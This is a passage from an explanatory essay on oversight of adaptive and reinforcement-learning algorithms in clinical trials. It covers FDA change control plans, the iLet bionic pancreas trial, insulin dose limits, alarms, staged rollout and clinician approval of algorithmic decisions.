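The draft also gives the board more freedom than a team testing phone prompts should give its reviewers. The board may need to depart from the planned rule if, for example, two doses work equally well but the higher one has an unexpected side effect. An algorithm whose reward measures only benefit would not account for the side effect. In a drug trial, the board must therefore be allowed to reject a correct update for safety reasons, and the protocol should include this permission.

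### FDA's change control plans

FDA can also authorise certain future changes to an AI-enabled medical device when it authorises the device itself. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the changes, gives a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan can cover both automatic and manual updates. The maker generally doesn't need a new submission for a change that stays within the authorised plan. FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

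The testing protocol is the most useful part for a trial team. It describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance against criteria set beforehand, and release the update. A team could use the same headings for its own updates and use the checks on data, arithmetic and test states as its criteria.

But the plan is part of an application to market a device and doesn't authorise a trial. A trial of a device that poses a significant risk needs separate permission from FDA. Validation is also difficult in practice. A maker can test a new version of software that reads X-rays on stored images before releasing it, but Trella and colleagues argue that a team can validate an online learning algorithm only after the trial has ended. Checks before activation can rule out certain faults in an update, but they can't show that the new policy will help the next patient.

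### Insulin doses that adapt

Insulin is a hard test for outside oversight. Too much can lower blood glucose enough to cause seizures, loss of consciousness or death. For someone with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, going without it can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within hours.

The iLet bionic pancreas is an insulin pump that works with a wearable glucose sensor. It starts from the person's weight alone, sets a dose every five minutes and adapts its dosing to that person. The user announces each meal as usual-sized, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates. Russell, Beck and colleagues (2022) tested the device in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 219 people to the device and 107 to their usual care for 13 weeks. Participants were aged 6 to 79.

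The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about the past three months. It fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent with the device and stayed at 7.7 percent with usual care. The share of time with glucose below 54 mg/dL, a dangerously low level, was about the same in both groups. Nobody had ketoacidosis. The FDA cleared the device in 2023.

Severe low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 with usual care. That sounds like a large difference, but it represents about ten episodes against three, and chance could easily explain it. It could also be real. To detect a true difference of that size with 80 percent power, a trial would need

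7.85 × (0.177 + 0.108) / (0.177 − 0.108)² ≈ 470 person-years in each group

or nearly 1,900 people per group for 13 weeks. A monitoring board that waits for severe episodes to add up would usually wait past the end of the trial. It needs rules based on earlier signs, such as time below 54 mg/dL, as well as a review of every severe episode.

The iLet learned during the trial in the sense that it used each person's data to adjust that person's later doses. The rules for adapting were fixed beforehand, and the device didn't explore by choosing doses at random. A false glucose reading could harm the person wearing the sensor, but it couldn't change anyone else's doses because the device learned about each person separately. In Oralytics, one false brushing time could have changed everybody's prompts.

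Reinforcement learning for insulin has so far taken a more cautious form in patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained an algorithm on hospital records and then tried it on 16 inpatients with type 2 diabetes. The algorithm had finished learning before the trial. The patients' average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe low blood sugar or high blood sugar with ketosis. The result is encouraging at best, because the trial was small and had no comparison group, and hospital patients' glucose often improves with closer attention. Even if each patient's risk of a severe episode had been one in six, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among 16 patients.

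Sun, Jankovic and colleagues (2019) went further in *A Dual Mode Adaptive Basal-Bolus Advisor Based on Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm revised its advice each day from the person's glucose the day before, which makes it a true online learner. But they tested it on 100 simulated adults over three simulated months. None of these three studies gave real patients insulin doses from an algorithm that both explored at random and pooled what it learned, as Oralytics did when choosing prompts.

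### What has to change when a dose can injure

The phone trials limited probabilities, but an insulin trial first has to limit the dose, and a single maximum isn't enough. For someone who uses 35 units of insulin a day, a common rule of thumb is that one unit lowers glucose by about 1,800/35, or 51 mg/dL. If the sensor wrongly reports 300 when the true value is 110, the dose calculated to bring it down to 120 is 3.5 units. That ordinary dose would pass any sensible maximum, but it is enough to lower glucose by 180. The limit has to account for insulin still active from earlier doses, and a sudden jump in the reading should require a second measurement.

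Safe limits also slow learning. If the algorithm may vary a dose by only 5 percent instead of 20 percent, the difference in glucose is about a quarter as large, and measuring it takes roughly 16 times as much data. A team may conclude that it can't learn safely and quickly enough from random variation, and that a fixed rule or a gradual adjustment like the iLet's is better.

An insulin pump's fallback can't choose doses at random, and it can't just stop delivering insulin, because that can cause ketoacidosis. When the iLet loses its glucose sensor, it can keep giving background insulin based on what it has learned and use finger-prick readings that the person enters. Even this kind of fallback is safe only for a while and can be wrong for someone whose glucose is already falling, so the person has to know immediately when it starts.

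Alarms have to work within minutes, because glucose falling at 2 mg/dL a minute drops from 100 to 54 in 23 minutes. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes gives four or five readings in that time. An email to the research team would be too slow to help. The alarm has to sound on a device the patient carries, without depending on the dosing algorithm or a remote server, and reach a relative or carer if the patient doesn't respond. Even after someone stops the algorithm, insulin already injected keeps working for hours.

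If the team pools data, it should release each new policy to a few patients first. If a policy causes a severe episode in 2 percent of patients each day, then over three days it would cause an average of six episodes among 100 patients but only 0.3 among five. However, there is only a 26 percent chance that the group of five would have even one episode in that time, so seeing none is weak evidence that the policy is safe. The team has to look at the group's glucose traces before giving the policy to more patients.

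### Should a human approve each decision?

A clinician may know something that the algorithm doesn't, such as that a patient is vomiting, fasting before an operation or starting a steroid that raises blood glucose. Unless the algorithm's state includes this information, it will recommend a dose without accounting for it. Requiring a clinician's approval also makes one identifiable person responsible for the dose, which matters to patients and hospitals.

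Outside oversight can work when decisions are infrequent. In *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system in youths with type 1 diabetes*, Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020) compared specialist physicians with fixed software designed to help health professionals adjust insulin doses. The software guided adjustments for half of 108 people aged 10 to 21, and physicians alone guided the rest, every three weeks for six months in both groups. Glucose was in the target range 50.2 percent of the time with the software and 51.6 percent with the physicians, which met the trial's test for showing that the software was not meaningfully worse. All three severe diabetes-related events occurred in the physicians' group, but that is too few to show that the software was safer.

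A human reviewer can't approve each dose from a pump because the decisions come too quickly. The 219 people using the iLet needed about 63,000 dosing decisions a day. At ten seconds each, a reviewer would need 175 hours to approve one day's doses, and most approvals would come hours too late.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. Nimri, Dassau and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes who use insulin pump and continuous glucose monitoring*, asked 26 physicians to adjust the pump settings of the same 15 patients. Fewer than half of the comparisons showed full agreement even on whether to raise, lower or keep a setting. Whether a dose gets approved may therefore depend on who reviews it.

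Clinician oversight can also bias the trial's results. Suppose the algorithm picks the higher of two doses with probability 0.5, and a clinician who sees the choice rejects half of the higher doses for the sickest patients. Those patients now get the higher dose with probability 0.25, while the log still shows 0.5. Because they get it less often than healthier patients do, the higher dose looks safer than it is. The clinicians' decisions also become part of the treatment being tested, so another hospital with different clinicians would be testing a different treatment.

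Much of this problem disappears if the clinician marks which doses are acceptable for the patient that day before the random draw. The algorithm then chooses only among those doses and the system records the list, so the probabilities stay correct. If only one dose is acceptable, the decision neither adds to the comparison nor distorts it. With this design, the trial tests the algorithm and the clinicians together, and its report should make that clear.

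How much people should approve depends mainly on how much time they have. If a hospital patient's dose changes once a day, a clinician should approve every dose. If doses change every few minutes, people can approve only the limits, the learning procedure and the response to alarms, and the device has to be safe between their visits. If the algorithm updates weekly or monthly, a person has time to review each new policy before it reaches patients.

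The rule for a missed review deadline should also be the reverse of the one for phone prompts, with an unreviewed dosing policy staying inactive. But the old policy isn't necessarily safe. A patient recovering from an infection may need less insulin than last week, and the old policy may not account for that. So when a review deadline is missed, someone has to call a clinician who can set the dose by hand.
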